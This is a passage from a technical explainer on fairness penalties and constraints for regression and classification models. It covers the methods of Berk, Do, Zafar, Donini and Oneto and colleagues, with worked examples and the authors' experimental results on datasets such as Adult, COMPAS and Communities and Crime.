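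In logistic regression this argument works only because the penalty applies to the linear score, which is the log-odds, and not to the predicted probability. The penalty treats the difference between scores of 0 and 1 the same as the difference between 4 and 5, although the first pair corresponds to probabilities of 50% and 73% and the second to 98.2% and 99.3%.

### The fairness definitions behind the penalties

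If every pair has the same weight, the group penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the groups' average scores. It is zero when the averages are equal, which is the mean parity condition from the first section. Weights that depend on the labels bring the penalties closer to equalized odds. The hybrid penalty is the closest because it compares the groups separately within each label. It still differs from equalized odds because it compares average scores rather than the shares of people above a cut-off.

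The individual penalty follows a different principle, known as individual fairness, that similar people should receive similar predictions. Here "similar" means having similar true outcomes. With a constant weight of 1, the penalty splits into three parts:

$$P_{\text{ind}} = \text{Var}(s \mid \text{group 1}) + \text{Var}(s \mid \text{group 2}) + (\bar s_1 - \bar s_2)^2.$$

In the four-prediction example these are 0.01, 0 and 0. If the predictions in group 2 are changed to 0.5 and 0.7, the same as in group 1, the two groups have identical score distributions and the model satisfies demographic parity at every cut-off. The individual penalty nevertheless doubles to 0.02, because it penalises variation within the groups as well as differences between them.

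Weights that depend on the labels reduce this effect but do not always remove it. Berk and colleagues describe their penalties as small for a perfect predictor. This is true for yes/no outcomes, because a perfect predictor gives people with the same label the same prediction. But for real-valued outcomes with the exponential weights, two people whose outcomes differ by one standard deviation add a weighted squared difference of 0.37 to the average even when both predictions are exactly right.

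A model that gives everybody the same score has a penalty of zero under all three versions. As the weight on the individual penalty grows, the fitted model therefore loses accuracy and approaches the best constant prediction. This is unavoidable with exponential weights, because every pair has some weight and so every difference must shrink to zero. With yes/no labels, a model could also avoid the penalty by giving one score to all repayers and another to all defaulters, but real features rarely allow this.

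The four-prediction example shows that the group penalty does not force predictions to be constant, but Berk and colleagues report that their models converged to the best constant prediction on every dataset. A likely reason is a second penalty in their objective, $\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert_2$, which shrinks all the coefficients to limit overfitting. They chose $\gamma$ separately for each fairness weight and found that it increased with that weight.

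### The Price of Fairness

Penalty values from different datasets are on different scales, so Berk and colleagues compare datasets by relative changes. Let $\theta^*$ be the most accurate model without a fairness penalty. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the Price of Fairness is

$$\text{PoF}(\alpha) = \frac{\min_\theta\,\text{loss}(\theta)\;\text{ subject to }\;P(\theta) \le \alpha P(\theta^*)}{\text{loss}(\theta^*)}.$$

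Suppose the unconstrained model has a mean squared error of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.04. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the penalty may be at most 0.01. If the best model within that limit has an error of 0.12, the Price of Fairness is 1.2, so cutting unfairness by three quarters increases the error by 20%. Berk and colleagues vary the penalty weight to trace the whole curve.

A ratio of this kind does not reflect how unfair the original model was. On a dataset where the penalty starts at 0.004, the same $\alpha$ requires a reduction to 0.001, which may increase the prediction loss substantially even though the original model was only slightly unfair.

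The Price of Fairness can never exceed the error of the best constant prediction divided by the error of the unconstrained model, because a constant prediction always satisfies the constraint. In linear regression this upper limit is $1/(1 - R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in outcomes that the model explains. The limit is 2.5 if the model explains 60% of the variance but only 1.25 if it explains 20%. A low Price of Fairness may therefore mean that the features predict little, and Berk and colleagues acknowledge that linear models perform poorly on some of their datasets.

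### A study of six datasets

Berk and colleagues measured these trade-offs on six datasets:

| Dataset | Target | Records | Smaller group | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above 50,000 dollars | 32,561 | 10,771 | Sex |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | 1,994 | 227 | Race |
| COMPAS | Violent reoffending within two years | 3,373 | 1,455 | Race |
| Default | Default by Taiwanese credit card users | 30,000 | 11,888 | Sex |
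| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 27,478 | 12,079 | Sex |
| Sentencing | Length of prison sentence | 5,969 | 385 | Sex |

They used linear regression for crime rates and sentence lengths and logistic regression for the other four targets. For every penalty, they trained a single model without the protected attribute as an input and a pair of models, one per group. They evaluated all models by mean squared error in 10-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the remaining tenth, once for each tenth. For the three largest datasets, they ran the cross-validation on random samples of 30% to 50% of the records and repeated it three times.

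*Optimization Hierarchy for Fair Statistical Decision Problems* (2019) notes that the double sum over cross-group pairs can make the individual penalty too computationally demanding on large datasets. Sentencing has only 385 people in its smaller group but more than 2.1 million cross-group pairs. Berk and colleagues drew a random sample of pairs twice the size of the smaller group, which is 770 pairs for Sentencing. They report that using more pairs did not substantially improve the curves and that using many more made the solver unstable for yes/no outcomes.

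It is not entirely clear which groups Berk and colleagues compare in Communities and Crime. They say they formed the groups by comparing population shares, but the variables they name include `blackPerCap` and `whitePerCap`. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), these are per-capita incomes that were rescaled separately, so their values can't be meaningfully compared. If the experiment used these variables, we can learn little about race from its results on this dataset.

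The trade-off between fairness and accuracy differed greatly across datasets. With the individual penalty, accuracy fell at a roughly constant rate as fairness increased on Adult, Communities and Crime, Law School and Sentencing. On COMPAS and Default, the models could reduce unfairness to a low level with almost no loss of accuracy, but the error rose steeply below that level. The individual penalty reduced accuracy more than the group penalty on most datasets, but on COMPAS and Default the group penalty reduced it more at low levels of unfairness.

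The Price of Fairness varied as much. It stayed low on COMPAS and Sentencing and rose steadily on Law School and on Communities and Crime. On Sentencing and on Communities and Crime, it was nearly the same for every penalty. On Default, it rose substantially for the group and hybrid penalties but was much more stable for the individual one. Berk and colleagues conclude that no general rule predicts the trade-off and that practitioners have to measure it for their own application.

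On the test data, separate models barely improved the trade-off on most datasets and sometimes made it worse. This is surprising because in theory they cannot do worse than a single model, since the two models could be identical. The Price of Fairness changed more in two cases. Separate models lowered it considerably for the group penalty on Law School but raised it for the individual penalty on Adult.

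Overfitting explains much of this. Separate models appeared to help a lot on the training data, but each is trained on less data. In Communities and Crime, the model for the smaller group has about 204 training communities and 128 features. Cross-validation selected a larger $\gamma$ for separate models, which shrank their coefficients and removed most of the advantage. The group penalty is also more prone to overfitting than the individual penalty, which helps explain why it sometimes increased prediction error more.

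Berk and colleagues suggest that the debate over whether models may use race or sex is "perhaps less consequential than expected", at least for linear models on these datasets. The evidence supports the claim only for those models and datasets. With more data per group, the shrinkage would be weaker and separate models might gain more.

### An extension to other outcomes and more groups

The pair penalty also works for counts, for outcomes with several classes, and for more than two groups. Do, Putzel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty*, extend it to generalized linear models, which compute a linear score $s$ and convert it into an expected outcome $\mu(s)$. The conversion depends on the type of outcome, and so does the way the penalty decides which people have the same outcome:

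| Outcome | Expected outcome | People the penalty compares |
|---|---|---|
| Real-valued | $s$ | Those in the same range of outcomes |
| Yes/no | $1/(1+e^{-s})$ | Those with the same label |
| Count | $e^s$ | Those with the same count, with extreme counts merged |
| Several classes | One score per class, converted into probabilities | Those in the same class |

For every two groups $k$ and $l$ and every outcome $y$, the penalty averages the squared score difference over the $n_{kly}$ pairs of people who share that outcome. The complete term is

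$$\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\sum_{k,l}\sum_{y}\frac{1}{n_{kly}}\sum_{(i,j)}(s_i - s_j)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of combinations of two groups and an outcome.

For yes/no outcomes, the penalty of Do and colleagues resembles the individual penalty of Berk and colleagues but weights the labels differently. If two groups each have 100 people, 10 with label 1 and 90 with label 0, there are 100 cross-group pairs in which both people have label 1 and 8,100 in which both have label 0. Berk and colleagues divide the sums for both labels by the total number of cross-group pairs, so label 1 accounts for only about 1% of the same-label pairs in the penalty. Do and colleagues average within each label first, which gives the two labels equal influence.

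The penalty is a stand-in for a more natural goal, which is that people with the same true outcome should have the same average prediction in every group. The squared gap between these averages is not convex in general, because $\mu$ may be curved. Do and colleagues therefore bound it from above. For scores $s_k$ and $s_l$ of people from two groups with the same outcome,

$$\big(E[\mu(s_k)] - E[\mu(s_l)]\big)^2 \le E[\mu'(s_m)^2]\;E[(s_k - s_l)^2],$$

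where $s_m$ lies between $s_k$ and $s_l$. The proof takes two steps. By the mean value theorem, the difference between two predictions equals the difference between their scores times the slope of $\mu$ at some point in between. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then separates the slope from the score difference. The logistic curve has a slope of at most $1/4$, so the squared gap in average probabilities is at most $1/16$ of the average squared score difference. If that difference is 0.16 among repayers, their average predicted probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points.

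For counts, the slope $e^s$ is unbounded, but Do and colleagues prove that a suitable constant still exists and does not depend on the penalty weight. They prove a similar bound for the gap between groups in log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits. A large enough weight therefore brings both gaps as close to zero as the user wants.

A small penalty guarantees a small gap, but the gap can also be small when the penalty is large because, as with the individual penalty, the average squared difference contains the variance of the scores as well as the squared gap between their means. When the pairs are drawn independently, the penalty need not disappear even if the groups' features have identical distributions, although Do and colleagues remark that it does so in the limit. For example, if half of each group scores 0.5 and the other half scores 0.7, the penalty is 0.02. The method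 thus shrinks the model even when there is no disparity to remove, and Do and colleagues have no theoretical result on how tight the bound is.

They also prove that the estimated coefficients converge to the true ones as the dataset grows, provided that the penalty weight shrinks at a suitable rate. This is more reassuring for statistical inference than for fairness, since the true coefficients may themselves produce unequal predictions. A bank that wants to keep disparity low as its dataset grows has to keep the penalty weight high and accept biased coefficient estimates.

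Training is fast. The penalty equals $\beta^\top D\beta$, where $\beta$ contains the coefficients and the matrix $D$ depends only on the data. The program computes $D$ once and then applies Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the objective to choose each step. On 45,222 Adult records, computing $D$ took 7 seconds and the rest of training took 9 seconds. Computing $D$ could be even faster. Because all pairs with the same outcome count equally, the program could calculate their contribution to $D$ from the two groups' average features and covariance matrices, without going through the pairs. This shortcut does not work with the exponential weights of Berk and colleagues.

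For real-valued outcomes, the method makes a further approximation by dividing them into ranges with equal numbers of people. It reduces the number of ranges until each contains somebody from every group. Starting from 100, this left an average of 25 ranges on a dataset of Parkinson's patients but only 2.75 on Communities and Crime, so "the same outcome" there means only being in roughly the same third of crime rates. Do and colleagues found that the number of ranges changed the trade-off curves but not their overall pattern.

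### The experiments of Do and colleagues

Do and colleagues tested the method on 12 prediction tasks from 11 datasets: five with yes/no outcomes, four with real-valued outcomes, two with several classes and one with counts. They averaged results over 20 random splits into 70% training and 30% test data, except on Adult, which has a fixed test set. No model received the protected attribute as an input. The main measures were the log-likelihood on the test data and its disparity between people from different groups with the same outcome.

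Do and colleagues' method was among the best on most of the yes/no and real-valued tasks, where it reduced disparity substantially with little loss of fit. The competitors included Berk and colleagues' individual and group penalties and the reductions for demographic parity and bounded group loss. On the other three tasks, Do and colleagues compared their method only with the unpenalised model, so the results show that the penalty can trade accuracy for fairness there, but not whether it does so better than the alternatives. The unpenalised model's disparities were large. On a survey of older Americans, for example, its squared error in predicting how many daily activities a person needs help with was 1.75 times as high for Black respondents as for white ones.

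Two choices favoured the new method. The main measure of disparity is the one that the method's penalty bounds, whereas the reduction for demographic parity is designed for a different goal, which does not take the true outcome into account. Do and colleagues also ran the reductions with Fairlearn's grid search rather than the full exponentiated-gradient search. When they measured performance and disparity with other statistics, such as mean absolute error for regression, the results were more mixed.

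### Variants with different weights

How a penalty behaves at large weights depends on its form. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) penalises differences in true positive rates, gives every group its own penalty weight, and solves the problem with the reductions approach. With extremely large penalty weights, the model predicts 0 for everybody in the reference group and 1 for everybody in the other groups, rather than a constant. A squared difference cannot push the model past equality in this way, because it is lowest when the difference is zero.

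Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, turn the individual penalty into a constraint. Their linear model splits each prediction into a part $z_i$ that depends on the protected attributes and a part that depends on the other features, after removing their linear association with the protected attributes. The constraint applies only to the first part:

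$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}|y_i - y_j|\,(z_i - z_j)^2}{\sum_{i,j}|y_i - y_j|\,(z_i^* - z_j^*)^2} \le r,$$

where $z^*$ comes from the unconstrained model and the user picks $r$ between 0 and 1. The program meets the limit by shrinking the coefficients of the protected attributes.

The R package *fairml* (Scutari, 2023) includes this constraint as `if-berk`, but it weights pairs in the opposite way to Berk and colleagues. Pairs count more when their outcomes are further apart, and the code in *R/fgrrm.R* ignores pairs with the same label when outcomes are categorical. With several protected attributes, a user who expects the original penalty therefore gets a constraint that is strictest for people with different outcomes.

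In a linear regression with one yes/no attribute, the direction of the weights makes no difference. Every cross-group pair has the same value of $(z_i - z_j)^2$, so the weights cancel and the ratio is the squared gap between the groups' average predictions, divided by the same squared gap in the unconstrained model. The option named after individual fairness therefore constrains only the group averages in this case. The four-prediction example would pass at any $r$, although its individual penalty is 0.01.

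## Convex constraints on group averages and correlations

Several convex methods limit only the gap between the groups' average predictions, as the `if-berk` option in *fairml* does when there is one yes/no attribute. They avoid the difficulty of counting approvals by replacing each yes/no decision with the score itself:

$$P[\theta^\top x > 0 \mid A = a] \;\longrightarrow\; E[\theta^\top x \mid A = a] = \theta^\top \bar x_a.$$

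The gap between two groups is then linear in $\theta$, and two linear inequalities keep it between $-c$ and $c$. Logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs) stay convex with these inequalities added. Unlike the individual penalty of Berk and colleagues, the constraint does not shrink differences within a group, so it does not push the model towards a constant prediction. But equal averages do not guarantee equal approval rates, which can mislead users.

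### Covariance with the protected attribute

Zafar and colleagues express the constraint as a covariance. Let $z_i$ be 1 for members of one group and 0 for everybody else, and let $\bar z$ be its average. They require

$$-c \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (z_i - \bar z)\,\theta^\top x_i \;\le\; c.$$

With two groups, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average scores, where $p$ is the share of people with $z_i = 1$. The same limit $c$ therefore allows a larger gap when one group is small. For example, $c = 0.01$ allows a gap of 0.04 between equal-sized groups but 0.11 if one group is a tenth of the population.

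An attribute with several values needs one covariance for each value, and several attributes need one each. Very small groups remain a problem. In an experiment on the Adult dataset, the classifier did not reach parity for the race category "Other", which covered only 0.8% of the data, too few people for a reliable estimate.

Zafar and colleagues stress that their model does not use the protected attribute after training, because American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision uses the attribute itself, from disparate impact, in which outcomes fall more heavily on one group. Their method tries to avoid both. An employer may also justify some disparate impact by business necessity, provided that no less harmful practice would serve as well. For this case they reverse the problem:

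$$\min_\theta \;\big|\text{covariance}(\theta)\big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss}(\theta) \le (1+\gamma)\,\text{loss}(\theta^*),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the unconstrained model. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the training loss may rise by at most 5%. A stricter version limits the loss of each person separately, which can ensure that nobody whom the original model approved loses that approval.

The experiments tested the constraints on Adult and on a marketing dataset of 41,188 bank clients, where the label is whether a client took out a term deposit and the protected attribute is whether the client is between 25 and 60 years old. Tightening $c$ raised the ratio of the groups' selection rates, which reached 100% on the training data at zero covariance. Accuracy was slightly better than that of an earlier regularised logistic regression on Adult and slightly worse on the bank data, although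 the earlier method also used the protected attribute at prediction time. A resampling method of Kamiran and Calders performed worst and never reached a ratio of 80%.

To reach parity on Adult, the models gave more women and fewer men a positive prediction. On the bank data, they reached it only by withdrawing positive predictions from the youngest and oldest clients, because this reduced accuracy less. The version with individual limits prevented such withdrawals by giving more people in both groups a positive prediction, but it was less accurate at the same ratio.

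Zafar and colleagues say they observed the link between covariance and selection rates only empirically. Their claim that equal selection rates imply a covariance near zero in a large sample is not true in general. If half of group $a$ scores −1 and half 1, while half of group $b$ scores −1 and half 3, the model approves half of each group, but the average scores differ by 1.

### Average scores as a stand-in for equal opportunity

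In *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018) apply the same device to equal opportunity. They call a model $\varepsilon$-fair if its average loss on people with a positive label differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the groups. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, this limits the gap in true positive rates. To make the constraint convex, they use the linear loss $(1 - yf(x))/2$, with labels of −1 and 1. The constraint then limits the gap between the groups' average scores among people with a positive label.

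Let $u = \bar x_{a,+} - \bar x_{b,+}$ be the difference between the average features of repayers in the two groups. The training problem for a linear SVM is

$$\min_w \sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\,1 - y_i w^\top x_i) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |w^\top u| \le \varepsilon.$$

Donini and colleagues also bound the error that the substitution introduces. On the training data,

$$\text{gap in true positive rates} \;\le\; \text{gap in average linear loss} + \hat\Delta, \qquad \hat\Delta = \frac12\sum_{g\in\{a,b\}}\Big|\hat E\big[\text{sign}(f(x)) - f(x) \mid y = 1, g\big]\Big|.$$

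The term $\hat\Delta$ is small when the scores are, on average, close to the −1 or 1 decisions they produce. Suppose every repayer in group $a$ scores 0.2, while half the repayers in group $b$ score 1 and half score −0.6. Both averages are 0.2, so the gap in linear loss is zero. But the model approves every repayer in group $a$ and only half of those in group $b$. Here $\hat\Delta$ is $(0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5$, which equals the gap in approval rates.

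A bank can compute $\hat\Delta$ after training to check the approximation, but the training problem does not constrain $\hat\Delta$ to be small. Donini and colleagues found values between 0.03 and 0.06 on five real datasets.

### Enforcing the constraint by changing the features

When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the constraint is the single equation $w^\top u = 0$. A linear model can satisfy it without a constrained solver. The developer picks the feature $i$ with the largest $|u_i|$, solves the equation for its weight $w_i$, and substitutes the result into the model. This is equivalent to dropping feature $i$ and replacing every other feature by

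$$\tilde x_j = x_j - x_i\,\frac{u_j}{u_i}.$$

Suppose the bank uses income in thousands of dollars, years in the current job and number of late payments. Among repayers, group $a$ averages 4 more in income, 2 more in years and 1 less in late payments, so $u = (4, 2, -1)$. The bank drops income, subtracts half of it from years and adds a quarter of it to late payments. The average differences between the groups' repayers become $2 - 0.5 \times 4 = 0$ and $-1 + 0.25 \times 4 = 0$, so any linear model on the two new features gives repayers in both groups the same average score on the training data. Implementations should use the formula from the published conference paper, because the fraction is upside down in the preprint. Using the preprint's version would make the difference in the first new feature −6.

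The change of features enforces the fairness equation exactly but alters the regularisation slightly. The term $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ in the original problem includes $w_i$, whereas a learner trained only on the new features does not penalise it. The two methods can therefore produce somewhat different models.

The step has the advantage of working with any linear learner. Donini and colleagues combined it with the lasso, a method that sets most weights to zero, on medical data with 279 features for detecting irregular heartbeats. The gap in true positive rates fell from 0.11 to 0.03, and accuracy fell from 79% to 77%. The fair model used about 8 features on average, compared with about 23 for the ordinary lasso.

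Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2020), in *Oblivious Data for Fairness with Kernels*, interpret this construction as a conditional expectation and extend it beyond yes/no attributes. Their simplest version replaces each feature with its deviation from the value expected given the attribute, $x - E[x \mid A]$. For example, a person's height becomes their height relative to the average for their gender. Of all features uncorrelated with the protected attribute, these are the closest to the originals in mean squared distance. Computing them requires each person's attribute at prediction time. The construction also does not use the labels, so its goal is demographic parity rather than equal opportunity.

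Oneto and Chiappa use the same kind of equation to learn features that several prediction tasks share. If the averages of these features are the same across groups, every linear model built on them also gives the groups equal average scores. With many tasks, the equations may leave no usable features, so the developer has to allow a small difference between the groups' averages.

### Results for equal opportunity

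Donini and colleagues tested their method on five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, the heartbeat data (Arrhythmia) and one on drug use. They discarded others on which an SVM's gap in true positive rates was 0.1 or less. The table compares three linear models that did not use the protected attribute as an input. One comes from *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2017), in which Zafar and co-authors constrain error rates. Each cell gives accuracy, then the gap in true positive rates.

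| Dataset | Plain SVM | Zafar's error-rate method | Donini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 75%, 0.11 | 67%, 0.05 | 75%, 0.05 |
| COMPAS | 73%, 0.13 | 69%, 0.10 | 73%, 0.07 |
| Adult | 78%, 0.10 | 76%, 0.05 | 75%, 0.01 |
| German Credit | 71%, 0.16 | 62%, 0.13 | 69%, 0.06 |
| Drug | 79%, 0.25 | 66%, 0.06 | 79%, 0.10 |

On Arrhythmia, COMPAS and Drug, the method cut the gap by about half or more with no loss of accuracy. The results on Adult and German Credit are weaker evidence, because a model that makes the same prediction for everybody has no gap and can still be fairly accurate. Predicting a low income for everybody is right about 76% of the time on Adult, and calling every loan good is right 70% of the time on German Credit. A nonlinear SVM that also received the protected attribute gives better evidence on Adult. It reached 81% accuracy with a gap of 0.01, while its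 unconstrained version reached 84% with a gap of 0.18.

The comparison with post-processing is harder to trust because it may underestimate how well post-processing works. The method of Hardt, Price and Srebro aims for a gap of zero, and it came very close in the 2018 experiments of Agarwal and colleagues. In this comparison, for linear models that received the attribute, it left a gap of 0.10 on Adult and 0.21 on COMPAS. The plain SVM's gap on COMPAS was only 0.17.

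### Bins for outcomes and attributes

Equal opportunity needs yes/no labels and distinct groups. Oneto, Donini and Pontil, in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, extend the approach to real-valued outcomes, such as grades, and to continuous attributes, such as income or age. They divide outcomes into $K$ bins with boundaries $t_1 < \dots < t_{K+1}$, and the protected attribute into $Q$ bins with boundaries $\sigma_1 < \dots < \sigma_{Q+1}$. The user picks the boundaries and treats values in the same bin as indistinguishable. For each combination of bins, let

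$$P^{k,q}(f) = P\big[f(x) \in [t_k, t_{k+1}) \;\big|\; y \in [t_k, t_{k+1}),\; s \in [\sigma_q, \sigma_{q+1})\big],$$

where $s$ is the value of the protected attribute. This is the probability that a prediction falls in the correct outcome bin, for people in outcome bin $k$ and attribute bin $q$. The model is $\varepsilon$-fair if these probabilities are similar across attribute bins:

$$\frac{1}{KQ^2}\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{p,q=1}^Q \big|P^{k,p}(f) - P^{k,q}(f)\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

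With two outcome bins and two groups, the measure is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. In the original lending example, the bank approves 80% of repayers in group $a$ and 70% in group $b$, and refuses 70% of defaulters in group $a$ and 80% in group $b$. Both gaps are 0.10, but the measure is 0.05 because half of the terms in the sum compare a group with itself.

With more than two bins, the measure is weaker than equalized odds because it does not depend on which wrong bin a prediction falls in. Suppose there are three bins and, in each group, 60% of predictions for people in the middle bin fall in the correct bin. The middle bin then contributes nothing to the measure, even if all the wrong predictions are too high in group $a$ and too low in group $b$.

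Oneto and colleagues also allow losses other than the yes/no test of whether a prediction falls in the correct bin. For example, a single outcome bin and a linear loss turn the definition into a comparison of averages over whole groups.

### The relaxed problem for kernel models

The probabilities $P^{k,q}$ are calculated by counting predictions inside a bin, so they are as hard to optimise as approval rates. Oneto and colleagues replace them with averages of the linear loss $f(x) - y$ and replace the training loss with a convex upper bound, such as squared error. Within each outcome bin, the constraint then compares averages across attribute bins.

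They apply this to kernel methods, which fit a linear model $f(x) = \langle w, \phi(x)\rangle$ to a large set of transformed features $\phi(x)$ and can therefore learn curved relationships. Let $u_{k,q}$ be the average of $\phi(x)$ over the training examples in outcome bin $k$ and attribute bin $q$. The problem is

$$\min_w \sum_{i=1}^n \ell_c\big(y_i, \langle w, \phi(x_i)\rangle\big) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{p,q=1}^Q\big|\langle w, u_{k,p} - u_{k,q}\rangle\big| \le \hat\varepsilon,$$

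where $\ell_c$ is the convex loss. If the differences $u_{k,p} - u_{k,q}$ form the columns of a matrix $G$, the constraint becomes $\lVert G^\top w\rVert_1 \le \hat\varepsilon$, where the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of absolute values. One bin may use up the whole tolerance if the groups match exactly in all the others.

The solver never has to compute $\phi(x)$. The best $w$ is a weighted sum of the transformed training examples, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i\phi(x_i)$, so both the loss and the constraint depend on $\phi$ only through the inner products $\langle\phi(x_i), \phi(x_j)\rangle$. A kernel function computes these directly. Oneto and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\gamma\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}$, and solved the problem with CPLEX, a commercial optimiser.

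The linear loss $f(x) - y$ compares the groups' average errors, whereas the kernel constraint compares their average predictions. The two agree if the groups have the same average outcome within each bin, which is approximately true when bins are narrow. With a single wide bin, they may differ considerably.

### The consistency theorem and the gap it leaves

The theory has two parts. One concerns sampling error and the other the replacement of probabilities by averages.

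For the sampling part, let $f^*$ be the most accurate model in the class that satisfies the fairness limit $\varepsilon$ on the whole population, for a given choice of loss in the constraint. Let $\hat f$ be the most accurate model on the training data under a looser limit, $\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon + m(\delta)$, with the margin $m(\delta) = (2Q-1)\sum_{k,q} B(\delta, n_{k,q})$. Here $n_{k,q}$ is the number of training examples in outcome bin $k$ and attribute bin $q$. The function $B(\delta, n)$ bounds the difference between average loss on $n$ examples and on the population, for all models in the class at once. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

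$$L(\hat f) - L(f^*) \le 2B(\delta', n), \qquad \text{disparity}(\hat f) \le \varepsilon + 2m(\delta'),$$

where $L$ is the average loss on the population, disparity is the sum of gaps without the division by $KQ^2$, and $\delta' = \delta/(4KQ^2 + 2)$. For suitable kernel models, $B$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The method is therefore consistent: as every bin fills up, the trained model's loss approaches or falls below that of $f^*$, and its disparity approaches the limit.

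The margins are large on realistic datasets. If there are ten outcome bins, two groups and 100 training examples in each of the 20 combinations, and $B$ is $1/\sqrt n = 0.1$, the margin is $3 \times 20 \times 0.1 = 6$, which corresponds to a gap of 0.3 between the groups in every bin. The theorem requires the user to loosen the training constraint by this much, but Oneto and colleagues set $\hat\varepsilon$ to zero in their main experiments. The accuracy guarantee then no longer applies, because $f^*$ may violate such a strict constraint on the training sample.

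For the approximation part, they define $\hat\Delta$ as an upper bound on

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{p,q=1}^Q \Big(\big|\hat P^{k,p}(f) - \hat P^{k,q}(f)\big| - \big|\hat L_l^{k,p}(f) - \hat L_l^{k,q}(f)\big|\Big),$$

where $\hat L_l^{k,q}$ is the average linear loss in a combination of bins. If $\hat\Delta$ is small, the convex constraint is a good approximation. The version of Donini and colleagues derived this conclusion from a condition on the scores. Here the condition is just the difference between the two measures of disparity, so the result is a diagnostic to compute after training and gives no reason to expect a small value. Oneto and Chiappa note that methods matching more than the averages, such as the variances, would be preferable but lead to non-convex problems.

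### Experiments on crime rates and student grades

Oneto and colleagues tested the method on Communities and Crime and on a confidential dataset of 5,000 students who enrolled at the University of Genoa in 2017–2018. They split the communities by percentage of Black residents into two groups, one of 970 with an average crime rate of 0.35 and one of 1,024 with an average of 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the students, they predicted average grades at the end of the first semester from 35 attributes, with men and women as the groups.

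They repeated a 10-fold cross-validation 30 times and measured error as the mean absolute difference from the outcome, in percent of the outcome. The baselines were unconstrained versions of the same models. They chose settings such as $\lambda$ in two ways: by accuracy alone, or by taking the least unfair option among those with nearly the lowest error. These are the results for the kernel model without the protected attribute, with ten outcome bins:

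| Training and choice of settings | Crime: error | Crime: disparity | Students: error | Students: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, accuracy alone | 8.7 | 0.18 | 12.2 | 0.19 |
| Unconstrained, fairness considered | 8.9 | 0.17 | 13.7 | 0.12 |
| Constrained, fairness considered | 9.0 | 0.11 | 14.1 | 0.06 |

When settings were chosen the same way with and without the constraint, the constraint reduced disparity by about a third on the crime data and by half on the student data, while the error hardly rose. On the student data, choosing settings with fairness in mind had already reduced disparity from 0.19 to 0.12. Together, this choice of settings and the constraint raised the error from 12.2 under ordinary training to 14.1, and most of that increase came from the choice of settings.

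The linear models followed the same pattern. Disparity fell from 0.16 to 0.11 on the crime data and from 0.23 to 0.15 on the student data, while error rose by 0.3 and 0.8 points. Giving the models the protected attribute generally made them slightly more accurate and slightly less fair.

For the kernel model, increasing the number of bins from 5 to 10 left the error on the crime data at 9.0, but using 20 bins raised it to 14.8. On the student data, 20 bins raised the error from 14.1 to 22.4. Disparity fell to 0.04 and 0.03, but its definition depends on the number of bins, so values for different numbers of bins may not be comparable. The error probably jumped because some averages rest on very few examples, and the constraint forces the model to fit their noise. In the crime data, 20 bins and two groups divide about 1,800 training communities into 40 combinations, and few communities with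 a small Black population have high crime rates.

Raising $\hat\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.01 gave the kernel model without the protected attribute the same error and disparity as its unconstrained version on both datasets, so a user who wants a compromise between the two has to search among values below 0.01.

Oneto and colleagues also kept the attribute continuous, using five bins for the percentage of Black residents and five for students' income. Disparity fell from 0.17 to 0.05 on the crime data and from 0.16 to 0.04 on the student data. The error rose from 8.9 to 10.5 on the crime data and from 15.9 to 17.8 on the student data, which were larger increases than with two groups.

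For models with two groups, $\hat\Delta$ was between 0.02 and 0.04, which Oneto and colleagues take as evidence that the approximation is good. When $\hat\varepsilon$ is zero, the averages match almost exactly on the training data, so $\hat\Delta$ should be close to the training disparity. The disparity on test data was between 0.06 and 0.19. If both figures use the same scale, this suggests that most of the remaining disparity arose because the constraint generalised poorly to new people.

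The absolute values are harder to interpret and less informative than the comparisons between rows. The definition of fairness averages over pairs of bins, but the formula for the reported disparity only adds them up. Percentage error is also undefined when the outcome is zero, which is the lowest possible crime rate in this dataset. The comparisons between rows, however, do not show whether the method outperforms a reduction or a pair penalty.

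### Capping the variance due to the protected attribute

Bins are unnecessary if the constraint applies to a correlation. Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues proposed a regression method of this kind in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints* (2018), which Scutari and colleagues describe and try to improve. Let $S$ contain the protected attributes and $X$ the other features, all with an average of zero. The method regresses $X$ on $S$ and keeps the residuals $U = X - SB$, which are uncorrelated with the protected attributes. It then predicts the outcome as $\hat y = S\alpha + U\beta$. Since the two parts are uncorrelated, the variance of the predictions is the sum of their variances, and the user can cap the share due to the protected attributes:

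$$\frac{\text{Var}(S\alpha)}{\text{Var}(S\alpha) + \text{Var}(U\beta)} \le r.$$

At $r = 0$, the coefficients $\alpha$ must be zero, and the predictions have no linear correlation with any protected attribute. For two groups, this is mean parity. At $r = 1$, the constraint has no effect.

A small $r$ still allows a substantial gap between the groups' average predictions. Suppose two groups are equal in size, $r$ is 0.1 and $U\beta$ has a variance of 0.09. The variance of $S\alpha$ can then be as high as 0.01, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2, or 0.63 standard deviations of the predictions. If one group is a tenth of the population, the same $r$ allows a gap of about 1.05 standard deviations.

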